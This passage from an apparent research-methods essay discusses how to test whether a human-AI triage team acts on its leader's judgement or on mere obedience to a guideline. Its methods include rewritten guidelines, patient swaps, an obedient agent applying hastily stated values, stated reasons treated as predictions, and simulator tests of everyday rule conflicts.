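The ambulance is the most revealing change for the leader's team because the guideline doesn't mention ambulances, and a physician who values order of arrival only for its fairness has a reason to reconsider. The researcher should ask her beforehand why order of arrival matters, to avoid deciding for her what is relevant. Swapping the patients on the screen checks for influences that nobody would defend, much as Haas and colleagues propose for language models. Each change needs to appear in many pairs, since a single pair proves little.

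### When the physician believes in the rule

A physician may follow the guideline because she thinks it is fair. The regression would then give the rule a high weight and her values about patients a low weight, just as it would if she obeyed without thinking.

Rewriting the guideline can help, but one new version isn't enough. Suppose the original favours younger patients, one new version favours older patients, and another favours the families of the hospital's donors. A physician who followed the original because she agrees with it will resist both new versions. One who thinks hospitals need a common rule may accept the version that favours older patients, but should refuse the one that favours donors' families. One who simply obeys will accept both. Before the test, the researcher should ask each physician which changes she would accept and why, and write down the behaviour each answer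 predicts.

In these tests, a refusal is better evidence than compliance. A decent physician may follow an outrageous rule in a simulation because she knows no patient will suffer, or because she assumes the researcher wants her to.

### A thoughtless leader with an obedient agent

An AI agent can also apply someone's values faithfully when that person has given them no thought. Suppose a physician rushes through a questionnaire about her values, and a pre-instructed agent then applies her answers to all 60 pairs. Her values would get a weight close to 1, and the decisions would change if a colleague's answers replaced hers. The team would appear to act on its leader's judgement, although nobody had judged any of the patients.

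The misdirected ambulance would probably expose this. If her only instruction was to favour whoever arrived first, the agent would still give the man the bed. It would do better only if it could work out the purpose of the instruction or had been told to hand unusual cases back to her. The researcher should therefore add facts that the instructions are unlikely to mention.

The researcher should also test the physician without the agent. She could judge the pairs and then consider facts she hadn't thought of. The researcher can then report separately how well the team responds to her and how well she responds to reasons. A better agent won't make her more thoughtful, though more time or discussion with colleagues might.

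### Reasons people give afterwards

Asking people why they decided as they did may not separate judgement from obedience, because people can sincerely justify choices they never made. Participants in Wu's experiment did this when their answers were swapped. Careful analysis of written explanations doesn't remove this doubt. Two raters who classified the cadets' explanations for Tossell and colleagues agreed closely, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement is good evidence of what the cadets wrote, but much weaker evidence of why the cadets decided as they did.

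A stated reason is more useful when researchers treat it as a prediction. If a physician says she chose the older of two patients because he arrived first, she should also choose a younger patient who arrived first. Researchers can write down what her reason implies for 20 new pairs of patients before she sees them. A stricter check is to have two outsiders predict her choices from the guideline and her earlier decisions, and give only one of them her explanations. If the explanations don't improve the predictions, researchers have little reason to think they describe how she decides.

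Even an invented reason could pass this check if the physician remembers it and tries to be consistent. Including some pairs that she judged before anyone asked for her reasons would help address this. If her reason also fits those earlier choices, a wish to be consistent can't fully explain the match.

The timing of the request for reasons also matters. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people who thought about their reasons before choosing paid more attention to moral norms. A physician who has to explain each decision in advance might therefore judge differently from one who doesn't. Awad and colleagues found no such effect in any of their 25 stories when participants rated the consequences before giving a verdict. But only about 50 people saw each story in each order, and rating consequences is a different task from searching for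 reasons. The safest course is to ask for reasons only after the main set of decisions, or to ask only half of the participants.

### Finding conflicts in real work

Cases in which the guideline conflicts with the physician's values may be rare. If they make up one triage decision in 50, a hospital would need about 1,000 decisions to collect 20. Researchers can't create more with real patients, because they would have to give a physician false advice or a worse guideline when someone's life depends on it.

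Tests could start with low-stakes everyday conflicts. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not legally cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule.

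A driving simulator could stage this conflict many times without frightening anyone. Researchers could remove the yellow lines, replace the cyclist with a wobbling child, change the colour of the car, or put a more cautious passenger in charge. They would first have to record each passenger's values, because Suryana and colleagues looked for reasons that justify a manoeuvre regardless of who holds them. The results might not carry over to hospitals, since someone willing to cross a yellow line may be very reluctant to break a triage rule. But if a team's decisions don't respond to its leader even on an empty road, there is little reason to expect that they would in a hospital.

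Hospitals also routinely make some of the necessary changes, since a different physician takes charge at the end of each shift and managers sometimes revise guidelines. Researchers could compare decisions before and after such a change, though the patients would also differ. To keep the patients the same, several physicians could judge anonymous records of past cases, some using the old guideline and some using the new one, without affecting anyone's treatment.

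Physicians will answer honestly only if it is safe. A physician who expects her managers to see every time she departed from the guideline has a good reason to follow it during the test, whatever she does on the ward. The researchers would therefore have to keep individual results from the hospital, even if the hospital is paying for the study.
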